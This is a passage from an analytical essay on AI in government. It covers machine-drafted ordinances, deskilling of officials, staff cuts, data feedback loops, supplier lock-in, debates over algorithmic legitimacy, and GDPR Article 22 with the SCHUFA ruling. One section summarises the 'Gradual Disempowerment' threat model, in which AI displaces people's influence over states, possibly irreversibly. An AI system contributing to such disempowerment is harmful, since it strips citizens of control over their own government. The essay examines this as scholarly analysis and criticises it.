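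Few legislators write their own bills. Staff and government lawyers draft most of them, and lobbyists supply text for some. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found more than 10,000 bills in American state legislatures that copied model texts from interest groups, and more than 2,000 of these had become law. Anyone who objects to machine-drafted bills therefore has to explain why they are worse than bills written by staff, government lawyers and lobbyists.

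Political scientists study such reliance as a relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out and may have different aims. The agent is a person or an organisation and need not be software. The principal can choose an agent who shares her aims, give clear instructions, inspect the work and dismiss the agent if it is done badly. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz pointed out in 1984 that legislators rarely inspect much themselves and rely instead on "fire alarms", their term for complaints from people whom a decision has harmed.

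If a data-centre company's lobbyist proposes a distance of 300 feet, councillors know which way the figure is probably biased and can ask a residents' group for another. ChatGPT has no client in Kingsland, which is a real advantage, but its drafts may still be biased, and councillors have no obvious interest to correct for. Staff have interests closer to the council's. They also remember why they chose a number, and they will take the angry phone calls if it is wrong.

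In Kingsland, the council delegated to Spell, whom it could question and dismiss, rather than to the chatbot he used, ChatGPT. An American paper for city attorneys, *LLMs in Municipal Practice* (2026), calls judgement a duty that lawyers cannot delegate, and the same applies to a city manager. If he decides that small homes should stand 500 feet from a subdivision and ChatGPT puts this into legal language, the council is relying on him as it did before. If the figure first appears in ChatGPT's draft and he keeps it without asking why, the council can still question him, but he has no reason to give.

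Fire alarms still work to some extent on machine-drafted laws. Floore noticed the missing hearing, and the council repealed the ordinance nine weeks after passing it. But she runs an organisation that watches for such things, and the ordinance had attracted a 700-acre project. A property owner who pays $25 for a second year has little reason to suspect that the city never meant to charge it. Gaddy, who was in charge of the water system, apparently learned of the mistake from a reporter.

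## How the capacity to decide without the machine is lost

Lee Spell could presumably write Kingsland's next ordinance without ChatGPT, since he had managed the city for nine years before his first recorded session with it. A government that has relied on software for a generation may have nobody with that kind of experience. It can lose the ability to decide unaided because its officials are out of practice, it has cut their posts, its records cover only the cases that software selected, or it cannot afford to leave its supplier. Researchers and auditors have measured parts of this loss in government, but much of the argument rests on evidence from other fields or on predictions.

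| What a government loses | Measured or recorded in government | Inferred or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Interviews only | Loss of skill among caseworkers, from studies of doctors and plant operators |
| Staff | Workforce figures, and a Danish system that failed | Whether AI can do the work of the posts cut |
| Representative data | Case files that consist mostly of suspects | How far the distortion grows over the years |
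| Freedom to change supplier | A few contracts and one slow replacement | What leaving would usually cost |

### Skills that officials stop using

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who operate automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how skills fade. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. She is left to do the tasks they could not work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over if it fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. But someone who only watches gets no practice, and when she has to act, something has usually gone wrong, which makes the task harder than normal. Bainbridge also thought the early automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, and worried that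 later operators would lack this experience.

The same could happen in a benefits office. Suppose a program settles 95 of every 100 claims and passes the other five to caseworkers. A caseworker who did the job before the program can tell what is odd about these five because she knows what an ordinary claim looks like, but her successor has seen only the odd ones.

The skill of judging a claimant's excuse may last longer than the skill of controlling a chemical process. The few direct measurements of skill after AI assistance come from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without the software in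 the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the software may not explain the whole fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway who worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of 5,013 examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

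| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The software had helped the inexperienced doctors only while it was on. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth fell by an estimated 7%, with a margin of error from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. That range is consistent with a small loss of skill but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, although the two studies counted different growths and neither was randomised. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with the software performed better afterwards, but it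 studied only six people.

All these doctors still examined every patient themselves. A caseworker whose program settles most claims does not examine every claim, so she might lose more skill than they did. The evidence about caseworkers is much weaker. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that they may lose skills and knowledge if they hand critical tasks to an assistant, but this is a prediction based on research on other kinds of work. In interviews for *Fault Lines* (2026), people in the British public sector said that officials trusted AI output too readily. One described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment and noticed that the summary was wrong. If she had not read it, her client might have received the wrong care plan. She still had the skill to catch the mistake, so the story illustrates what an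 office could lose but is not evidence that any skill has been lost.

Recruiters' work is somewhat similar to that of officials who judge people from files. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) reports that some junior recruiters feared they could not do parts of their job without AI, though nobody tested whether the fears were justified. Other recruiters in the study had used AI to learn about fields they were hiring in.

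### Posts that go before the software works

New Zealand and the Netherlands both announced large staff cuts in 2026, partly because they expected AI to make up for the lost staff. The New Zealand Government's *Public service to be overhauled* (2026) says the core public service will shrink to about 55,000 people by mid-2029 through digitisation, mergers, simpler processes and not replacing people who leave. RNZ's *Nearly 9000 public sector jobs to go, government agencies to merge* (2026) reports that this is 8,700 fewer people than in December 2025, a cut of about 14%. The public servants' union, PSA (2026), replied that no country had evidence that AI could replace workers on this scale.

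The Dutch government wants to cut about 25,000 of its 160,000 posts, and some parts of ministries, inspectorates and other agencies could lose 45% or 60% of their staff. The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026) reports that the cabinet announced these savings in October but will not present its plans for using AI until early 2027. The cabinet therefore cannot have based the number of cuts on a finished assessment of what the software can do.

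Announced cuts do not always happen. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, points out in The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) that the Dutch government hired more people after earlier reductions. Central government grew by 3,934 full-time posts in the first half of 2025, when it was already planning to save money on staff, according to a document from the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2026).

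An agency can also lose expertise without cutting jobs. Members of the Tweede Kamer noted that the Dutch tax service, the Belastingdienst, which has about 28,000 employees, expected to lose the equivalent of 9,000 full-time staff by 2028. The service plans to maintain its staffing and knowledge while making the work less labour-intensive, according to its strategy document. These aims may conflict, because an office that expects software to take over a task has little reason to spend years training someone new to do it.

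Denmark has already had to return to manual work after a system failed. Its tax authority, SKAT, collected debts owed to public bodies and planned to use a single system, EFI, to do so. In the 2009–10 parliamentary session, the national audit office's report *Beretning om SKAT's fusion af inddrivelsesområdet* led parliament's auditors to criticise SKAT because EFI was not ready and SKAT had not ensured that it had staff with the right skills. A tax minister later told the Danish parliament that SKAT would have 850 fewer staff-years in 2016 than in 2013, as part of a move to more digital work. The government had meanwhile added staff, partly because EFI was late. A minister conceded to parliament that arrears were still rising and that the delay had prevented the expected efficiencies.

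According to Rigsrevisionen's *Beretning om udvikling af det nye inddrivelsessystem og tilslutning af fordringshavere*, SKAT shut EFI down in 2015 because of serious errors. The government told Folketinget that collection would rely largely on manual casework until a new system was ready, around 2019. The manual work did not go well. According to a report on 2018 published by Folketinget, the authority had to hire many new employees, and for most of the arrears it only deducted money from debtors' tax refunds.

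This case is the best evidence from a government that going back to human work is hard, but automation was not the only cause of the difficulty. The 850 staff-years covered the whole of SKAT, and the auditors had criticised its staff's skills before EFI existed. The Copenhagen Post reports that auditors blamed SKAT's problems on management decisions, a lack of resources, employees' poor knowledge of the rules and missing software. Bad data also slowed collection in 2018, so even experienced staff would have struggled.

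### Records that cover only what the system picked

When an agency uses a program to choose whom to inspect, it also chooses which cases the next version of the program will learn from. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 benefit claims, 5% of them fraudulent. For an accidental reason, such as where the inspectors' office is, the agency inspects North four times as often as South.

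| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 500 |
| Claims inspected | 800 | 200 |
| Frauds found | 40 | 10 |
| Frauds found as a share of inspections | 5% | 5% |
| Frauds found as a share of all claims | 0.4% | 0.1% |

An analyst who treats every claim without a recorded fraud as honest will train a program that rates people in North as four times as risky. If the agency then divides next year's 1,000 inspections in proportion to the frauds it found, North gets 800 again, and inspectors again find 80% of the frauds there. The records seem to confirm the program every year, although the districts are equally honest.

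The agency can notice the mistake by comparing frauds with inspections instead of with claims, but only while it keeps inspecting enough people in South. If it cut inspections there to 20, it would have a 36% chance of finding no fraud (0.95²⁰), and might conclude that South needed no inspectors. The inspectors used to know both districts, but they would be unlikely to correct this from experience, because if they go only where the program sends them, their knowledge will have the same gap as the data.

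The example is a calculation, not a measurement, and the strength of the effect in practice depends on how an agency builds its program. In Amsterdam, city employees had chosen the one-sided cases in Smart Check's training files, and the city stopped the pilot before the model could supply much of its own training data.

### The cost of leaving a supplier

An agency can also have capable staff and good records but be unable to use them without one company's software. Over the years, the supplier stores the agency's case files in its own format, its programmers turn the law into code, and the agency's employees learn its screens. A new supplier would have to convert the files and rewrite the rules, and the employees would have to retrain. Changing supplier saves money only if

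yearly saving × years of the new contract > cost of moving.

If a rival supplier would charge an agency £2 million a year less for five years, but moving would cost £15 million, the agency would spend £15 million to save £10 million. Its present supplier could raise the price by almost £1 million a year and switching would still lose money. The agency would face the same obstacle in returning to manual work if officials could not read the files without the software.

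A change of system can involve many people. When Denmark replaced EFI, the new system could collect a debt only after the public body that was owed the money had connected to it, according to Rigsrevisionen. The Dutch tax service, the Belastingdienst, has tried to limit its dependence on a supplier in advance. It told parliament in a letter that it would run a new system in its own data centres, where its own employees would maintain the servers. This gives it control over who can use the software and data, though it may still need the supplier to change the program when the law changes.

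Politicians have begun to worry about such dependence, particularly on foreign companies. The Straits Times describes concern in Britain about American cloud providers and a £330 million health data contract with Palantir, an American software company. The Dutch government says it will favour domestic and European suppliers in its AI programme. This policy reduces the risk of foreign pressure but not the cost of moving from one European supplier to another.

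### Where the saved time goes

Automation could also make officials better at judging cases. If a program handles the simple cases, officials have more time for the difficult ones and get more practice at them. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) supports part of this view. It finds that inspectors, caseworkers and other frontline staff still exercise judgement when they interpret rules, supervise systems and deal with exceptions, so AI changes how officials use their discretion more than whether they have any.

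Few figures show what officials do with the saved time. The UK Treasury's *£16 billion productivity boost delivers better value and better services for taxpayers* claims that a digital assistant at the tax authority helped handle 6.3 million interactions in 2024–25 and freed about 400 staff for more complex work. The Treasury did not say what that work was or whether taxpayers noticed any improvement. More generally, the Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* (2026) asks ministers to show where their claimed savings came from.

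France measured the time saved more precisely. In a 10-month trial, a conversational assistant cut the time public employees spent on writing by about 12% and on summarising documents by 16%, according to The Straits Times. An official who writes for two hours a day and summarises for one would save 24 minutes, or 5% of an eight-hour day. That would be useful but far less than the 15% of posts the Dutch government wants to cut, although the Dutch plan also relies on abolishing 500 rules a year.

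Officials may spend some of the time on work that AI creates. The Straits Times also describes research by Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School and his colleagues, who documented 84 cases in 11 countries of people using AI to send governments a surge of complaints, court claims and other requests. Officials may also spend time on the wrong cases. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* cites caseworkers who said that predictive scores encouraged them to attend to "easier" clients.

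An agency can use each hour that AI saves either to work on harder cases or to cut staff. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, hopes AI will give its staff time for matters they now leave too long, while the Dutch cabinet is counting on it to reduce the number of officials. Britain may face the same pressure, since Harvey-Rich (2026) warns in *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions* that the government's budgets already assume large productivity gains.

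### A state that needs fewer people

So far the danger has been that officials cannot take a decision back from a machine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments may also lose their reasons to care what people want. Their argument about states has five main premises:

1. Governments serve people partly because people vote, and partly because the state needs them to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army.
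2. AI could come to do most of this work and to generate much of the income that states tax.
3. A state that depends less on its people has less reason to heed them, even if elections continue.
4. Governments will adopt AI anyway, to save money and to keep up with rival states.
5. People's loss of influence over the state, the economy and culture will reinforce itself, and may become impossible to reverse.

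Kulveit and colleagues support the third premise with the example of states that live on oil revenue. Such governments can tax their citizens lightly and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, which makes them less dependent on everyone else. Officials matter to the argument because they apply the law with some discretion, and police officers and soldiers matter because they can refuse an order. Robodebt had a whistleblower because it still had officers who could see the mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues think that in the extreme case, people would lose so much influence that they could no longer secure their basic needs, and humanity might die out.

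Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats technology as what drives society and leaves too little room for people to interpret what is happening and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence, but none that would slow it. They also extend current trends as though people's attitudes would stay the same. Jedlička expects conflict, and thinks it could reverse or redirect the trend.

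Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making resistance harder. Events in 2026 give each side some support. France's government said it would not accept an AI that replaces civil servants, which is the kind of resistance Jedlička expects. But New Zealand's parliament used an urgent procedure to pass a law allowing automated welfare decisions, despite the union's opposition.

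The comparison with oil states is also uncertain. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a stable democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. Democracies that adopt AI would start with elections, courts and a free press, although Kulveit and colleagues expect such institutions to lose influence even if they survive in form.

Current cuts are far too small to test the argument. After the cuts, New Zealand would have 55,000 public servants, more than the roughly 47,000 it had in 2017, and the Netherlands would have about 135,000 officials, up from about 113,000 in 2018. Both plans exempt the police and the armed forces, whose ability to refuse orders is central to the argument, and New Zealand intends to spend part of the savings on strengthening them.

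## Whether government by algorithm can be legitimate

Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state that no longer needs its people would stop serving them. Other critics object to government by algorithm even if it serves people well, because they think it would lack legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions and force people to comply. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that such critics often use the word without engaging with the political philosophy behind it. One exception is Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), which argues that public decisions lose legitimacy when people can no longer take part in them or understand them.

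### Danaher's argument

Philosophers disagree about what makes a procedure legitimate. Instrumentalists think it is legitimate if it produces good results. Proceduralists think legitimacy depends on qualities separate from the results, such as whether the people affected can understand the decision and contribute to it. Danaher thinks both matter. He points out that a court judged only by its results could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, while a respectful discussion could justify a decision with clearly bad consequences if only procedure counted.

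His model is an argument for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, which the American philosopher David Estlund set out in order to reject it:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge procedures by these outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than others how to reach the better outcomes.
3. Procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the authority.
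4. Therefore, giving authority to a knowledgeable elite makes government more likely to be legitimate.

Estlund objects that a government must be able to justify its procedures with reasons that the people under it can understand. Experts may fail to do this because they cannot put their knowledge into words, or because nobody else can follow them. Danaher thinks computer systems are even more likely to fail. His own argument is shorter:

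1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
3. Therefore, growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, some of which use a program that puts each item wherever there is space, so a kettle might sit next to a novel. The workers know that this saves space, but they cannot find anything unless the program plots a route for them. Danaher expects governments, similarly, to adopt each system because it works and end up with a collection of systems that nobody can follow.

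He does not expect citizens to read code, but he wants them to know more than a system's purpose. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, taxpayers must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, because a state that treats them as moral equals owes them that. Governments could in principle insist on systems that people can understand, but companies and agencies want to keep their methods secret, machine learning often produces no rule that anyone can read, and programs run on top of other programs written by different teams.

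### Why he doubts the remedies

The writer Evgeny Morozov urges people to sabotage such systems. Danaher doubts that this is practical, since data-collecting technology is everywhere, and he is not sure it would be right. Tax agencies are short of staff, and a program can find patterns in financial records that inspectors would miss. Danaher also cites Tal Zarsky's argument that automation could be fairer because it could protect minorities from officials' hidden prejudices, and that privileged people may dislike it for that reason. He does not endorse the argument, because programs can reproduce the same prejudices.

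He then considers ways to keep the systems while preserving people's part in them. Human review fails if the reviewer cannot understand the program. Even if experts can understand it, citizens and judges have to trust them, which brings back epistocracy. Drugs or implants that improved people's thinking would help only if they raised it far above the normal human range. Citizens could film officials to hold them to account, but the footage would not help them understand an algorithm.

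Another remedy is a personal program that helps each citizen understand the government's programs, which is easier to imagine now that anyone can paste a decision letter into a chatbot. Danaher objects that citizens would depend on whoever built the assistant, and that taking its advice is not the same as understanding. He mentions human-computer chess teams, in which top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer. But chess teams only need to win, while the assistant is meant to help citizens understand. If a claimant learns from a chatbot that her decision letter overlooked an exemption, she can read the rule herself and appeal, which gives her a larger part in the decision than she had before. Danaher allows that several remedies might work in combination.

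### Officials are hard to understand too

The demand that automated decisions be comprehensible looks less reasonable if human decisions are not comprehensible either. In a 2010 review of research on judges, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer found that the reasons judges gave for their sentences were an unreliable guide to what had influenced them. In one study of bail, judges said they had weighed many factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

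A reply to Danaher published in 2022 develops this point with the story of a queen who tries criminal cases. She is biased and gives harsher judgments when she is hungry. A sage who never explains herself starts telling the queen how likely each defendant is to be guilty, and independent auditors find that this makes the queen's verdicts more accurate. Most people would welcome the sage. They would also be glad if the queen became more accurate through experience, even if she could not explain her new skill. So it seems inconsistent to object if she simply defers to a sage who is just as accurate.

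The best answer is that a judge's reasons not only report her thoughts but also commit her to a justification that the defendant can attack. If she says she set a high bail because he has no job, and he proves that he has one, a higher court can change the decision, even if she was really following the prosecutor. The sage gives him nothing to disprove. Comprehension in this sense requires the agency to state a ground for its decision and to reconsider if that ground turns out to be false. An agency that uses a learned score can meet this condition, but not by having a language model write a plausible explanation and then keeping the result whatever the citizen proves.

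The 2022 reply also points out that most voters know little about how government works, with or without algorithms, because one vote is so unlikely to matter that learning isn't worth the effort. Algorithms may therefore do little to reduce their understanding. This is true of voters in general, but a woman who has just received a demand for $5,000 has a good reason to find out how the agency calculated it, and it matters whether she can afford to. The same reply compares understanding an algorithm to attending a public meeting that people can reach only by helicopter, which is open to everyone in theory but not to the poor.

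Citizens also accept expert bodies whose work they cannot follow. Few people could check the models a central bank uses to set interest rates. Coglianese and Lehr (2019) argue that agencies can satisfy demands for transparency by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning, roughly the level of explanation Danaher considers too low. Danaher answers that dependence on experts is a compromise, and that people should reduce it if they can. A stronger answer would be that some of a central bank's critics understand its decisions, even if most citizens do not. The bank publishes its reasoning, other economists attack it, and the legislature can change the bank's goal. Journalists could criticise Smart Check in the same way because Amsterdam released it to them.

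Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, also thinks Danaher oversimplifies. In his view, opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to a violation of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public, and algorithms do not seem to have obligations in the relevant sense. This makes it hard to condemn an imagined state ruled by algorithms alone. It matters less for existing governments, because an agency that uses an algorithm does have obligations. If the agency cannot tell a claimant why it stopped her payment, it has failed to meet an obligation to her.

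### Sætra's magical box

A bolder reply is that good enough results would make comprehension unnecessary. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, imagines a society that discovers a box of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it answers with policies. Rigorous tests show that it does much better than human experts, but nobody can work out how. Sætra argues for using such a box, and perhaps a future AI, from three premises:

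1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what these are.
2. It should adopt the policies that are best by this standard.
3. In certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic policy, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies.

He calls the defence shallow partly because he assumes the third premise and sets aside problems such as bias and privacy. He replies to Danaher that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that people can judge a policy by its results. Advice better than our own may be too advanced for us to understand. He also thinks participation could increase, because basic values are easier to debate than the details of tax law. Citizens would choose the goals, a human council would supervise the machine, and backup arrangements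 would be in place in case it failed.

Estlund also objected that epistocracy, by giving the educated extra power, would favour the social groups they come from. Sætra suggests that such objections apply more easily to people than to computers. But he concedes that real systems reflect the values of the people who build them, many of whom want to make a profit.

The weakest part of the defence is its separation of values from expertise, which Habermas had already criticised. Sætra suggests that AI could set speed limits to keep traffic moving while minimising casualties, but these aims conflict. Suppose a higher limit would save drivers 100,000 hours a year and cause two more serious injuries. The higher limit is better only if

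harm of one serious injury < value of 50,000 hours of drivers' time.

Citizens who voted for "fast and safe roads" have not said whether they agree with a particular trade-off between speed and safety. If they must decide this and every similar question, they will be doing most of the work of ordinary politics. If the machine decides for them, it sets values, and they lose their part in the decision even if the machine never makes a factual mistake.

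The story also depends heavily on the box's test results. A government can count crashes, but it would need decades to test a school policy, and people would still disagree about what a good education is. Sætra did not claim that AI could already fill the role, and he has since joined other writers in warning against "diluting" democracy. According to the University of Oslo, he argues that if human involvement in politics matters to people, they might need new and stronger defences of it.

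### Comparing software with real officials

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, make a more modest case. They ask whether an algorithm would do a particular job better than the people who do it now, not whether it would be perfect. People get tired, have racial prejudices and give in to groupthink. Their Regulatory Review essay, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), mentions the US tax authority, which had a backlog of as many as 35 million returns. Someone who waits a year for a refund is harmed by the delay even if she understands the process.

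This is a sensible way to choose between a clerk and a program for sorting tax returns. But Coglianese and Lai concede part of Danaher's case by setting conditions. The agency must be able to state its goal precisely, have relevant and current data, check that the software improves on existing practice, and let the public take part in its design and oversight. When legislators have not agreed on a goal, such as how much hardship a penalty should cause, the agency has no standard for judging either the official or the program.

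Comparing software only with existing practice can also leave out a third option, a properly staffed office. The tax authority was planning to hire up to 10,000 people, so that might have been the fair comparison. Being better at a task also does not by itself give anyone the right to do it, just as a neighbour who would manage your money better than you do still needs your permission.

### Officials who refuse

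Coglianese suggests in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that algorithms might be "more faithful agents of democratic institutions". Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks too much faithfulness is dangerous. He argued in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review in December 2025, that liberal democracy depends on friction. When officials argue with their superiors, demand justifications and drag their feet, they slow down rash or tyrannical uses of power.

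Livermore would reserve the word "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms support institutions that people still run. He calls a system "algoarchy" when it no longer has places where people could resist. Danaher's definition of algocracy covers both. Livermore thinks having a person approve each decision does not prevent algoarchy, because isolated workers who click "approve" all day have no real chance to argue with anyone. He would allow more automation in some areas than others. Albania's plan for public tenders may be defensible because corruption there is such a problem, whereas a caseworker who handles disability benefits needs room to respond to what claimants tell her about their lives.

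An agency that replaces its caseworkers with software probably also loses some potential whistleblowers. Suppose each person who works on an unlawful policy has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it. If the policy needs 1,000 caseworkers, the chance that at least one reports it is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it needs only 20 engineers, the chance is 2%. This example assumes that people decide independently, and it ignores the possibility that engineers may be better placed to notice a problem.

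One objection to relying on officials to refuse bad policies is that they also obstruct lawful ones. In 2015, just after the Supreme Court ruled that the constitution protects same-sex marriage, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences because she objected to such marriages. A program would have issued the licences. Officials who resist may be wrong, and refusal is not a reliable safeguard even against bad policies. Most of the officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal applied the rule, and Robodebt went ahead despite legal warnings.

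Livermore's claim is more convincing for some kinds of refusal than for others. Davis withheld something people had a right to. When a police officer refuses to detain someone without legal grounds, the person stays free while a court considers the matter. A government that automates licences and benefit payments therefore gives up little protection, as long as a person handles any denials. It gives up much more if it automates arrests or the seizure of wages. Even in those cases, officials should refuse openly, so that a court can overrule them if they are wrong. This view is narrower than Livermore's, since he also values officials who quietly delay.

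Livermore writes that "an algorithm will always salute sharply and carry out its orders". This is true of coded rules but not quite of language models, which companies train to refuse certain requests. Such refusals could stop some abuses, but the company would then decide which orders a government's software may refuse, and voters have even less control over the company than over officials.

### What citizens accept

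Researchers have also asked citizens which automated decisions they would regard as legitimate. A government needs to know this if it wants people to comply willingly. But the answers do not settle whether the decisions are legitimate, because a majority may accept a system that mistreats a minority.

| Decision | Participants | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| EU policy | 572 people | They saw the existing human arrangements as the most democratic |
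| Where to build wind turbines | 1,205 Germans | Decisions by people alone scored slightly higher on democratic input than decisions by people with AI |
| Child protection | 3,245 Finnish citizens and 842 senior administrators | Transparency and human discretion made algorithms more acceptable, especially to the administrators |
| Who gets a COVID-19 vaccine first | 1,602 people in Germany | Legitimacy depended partly on which group people wanted to favour, whether a person or an algorithm decided |

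*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a research review, reports that German participants in a 2020 experiment by Starke and Lünich found AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and consistently rejected AI that decided alone. The review also cites a survey of 142 countries in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. The people most likely to introduce these systems may therefore overestimate how welcome the systems are.

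*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes a survey experiment with 3,594 answers, divided equally between tax, welfare and bail decisions. Of these answers, 49.0% favoured less AI, 31.7% the current level and 19.3% more. About 59% of the answers came from conditions that dealt with dependency on AI, or with whether people can contest or assess it, so this is not a neutral poll. Participants rated their trust in their government at an average of 3 out of 7, so some may have been objecting to the government more than to its software.

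People's views of an algorithm also depend on who would decide instead. In an experiment published in 2023, people from racial minorities preferred an official from a minority to an AI system, but had no clear preference between AI and an official from another group. This gives some support to Zarsky's suggestion that human discretion appeals less to people who expect it to be used against them.

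Another experiment counts against Danaher's premise that algorithms limit participation and comprehension. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display shows these experiences alongside the predicted support for the policy. All 181 participants saw decisions that went against their preferences, but those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and understood other people's views better. The software helped people understand each other but did not govern them, so the result does not justify an agency's use of a program to refuse benefits. But it shows that Danaher's premise depends on what the software is used for. A government could misuse such a display to make people content with bad decisions.

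Better performance by algorithms may not overcome the remaining resistance. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe 2024) attributes people's preference for human decision-makers partly to a desire for agency. If this is right, many members of the public share Danaher's concern about participation.

### Where the argument still holds

Danaher's argument goes too far if applied to every system that citizens do not fully understand, since it would also condemn central banks and many judges. But a narrower version is still sound. A government loses legitimacy when it punishes people, or takes away something they depend on, for reasons that neither they nor anyone independent can examine and contest. It also loses legitimacy when it lets software settle conflicts between values that legislators should have settled.

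This version does not affect Austria's automatic family allowance, which takes nothing from parents. A general explanation of the program may be enough when it chooses whom to audit, provided that independent auditors can inspect the program and taxpayers get a hearing before they have to pay anything. Detention, findings of fraud and the recovery of debts need specific grounds that the person can dispute. No explanation is enough for choosing the size of a penalty, because the problem is who made the choice.

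The hardest case is an opaque system that is much better than people at a coercive task. Suppose a program could identify children in danger far more accurately than caseworkers, but nobody could explain how. Rejecting it would leave some children at risk, and Danaher's own view allows a large enough benefit to outweigh some loss of comprehension. A legislature could let the program decide which families caseworkers visit first, but still require caseworkers to present a court with evidence that the parents can answer before anyone removes a child.

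## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

To have a court overturn an automated refusal, a claimant needs a rule that sets out when a person must take part in a decision and what that person must do. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefit has a legal effect. Selecting someone for a fraud investigation is harder to classify, although demands for bank records and unannounced home visits, as in Amsterdam, could well count as significant.

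An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects her rights. Public authorities mostly need authorisation by law, because someone who depends on a benefit is rarely free to refuse consent. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

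### When a score counts as the decision

An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve every result. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores for how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, the company outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

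The judges identified three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. They held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effects were significant because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Since the score played a "determining role", it was itself an automated decision.

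In a case brought by OQ, who had been refused a loan, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit score produced automatically by the agency SCHUFA is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, people in OQ's position would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA, which knew how it had produced the score, denied having made a decision, and the bank that made the decision did not know how the score was produced. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A national law that authorises automated decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their views and challenge the result. This matters for public authorities because Article 22 itself lists those rights only for decisions based on a contract or consent.

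A welfare office that buys scores from a vendor is in much the same position as OQ's bank. The judgment is less clearly relevant if an agency calculates the score itself and one of its officials decides, since the agency then has all the information. A court might instead ask whether the official really took part. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018 require more than a token gesture from the reviewer, who must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

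The SCHUFA test depends on what usually happens to people with a bad score, while compliance with the guidelines depends on what the official did. An official who reads every file and independently agrees with the program in 95% of cases satisfies the guidelines, but someone who saw only the agreement rate might think the program was deciding.

### The explanation a person can demand

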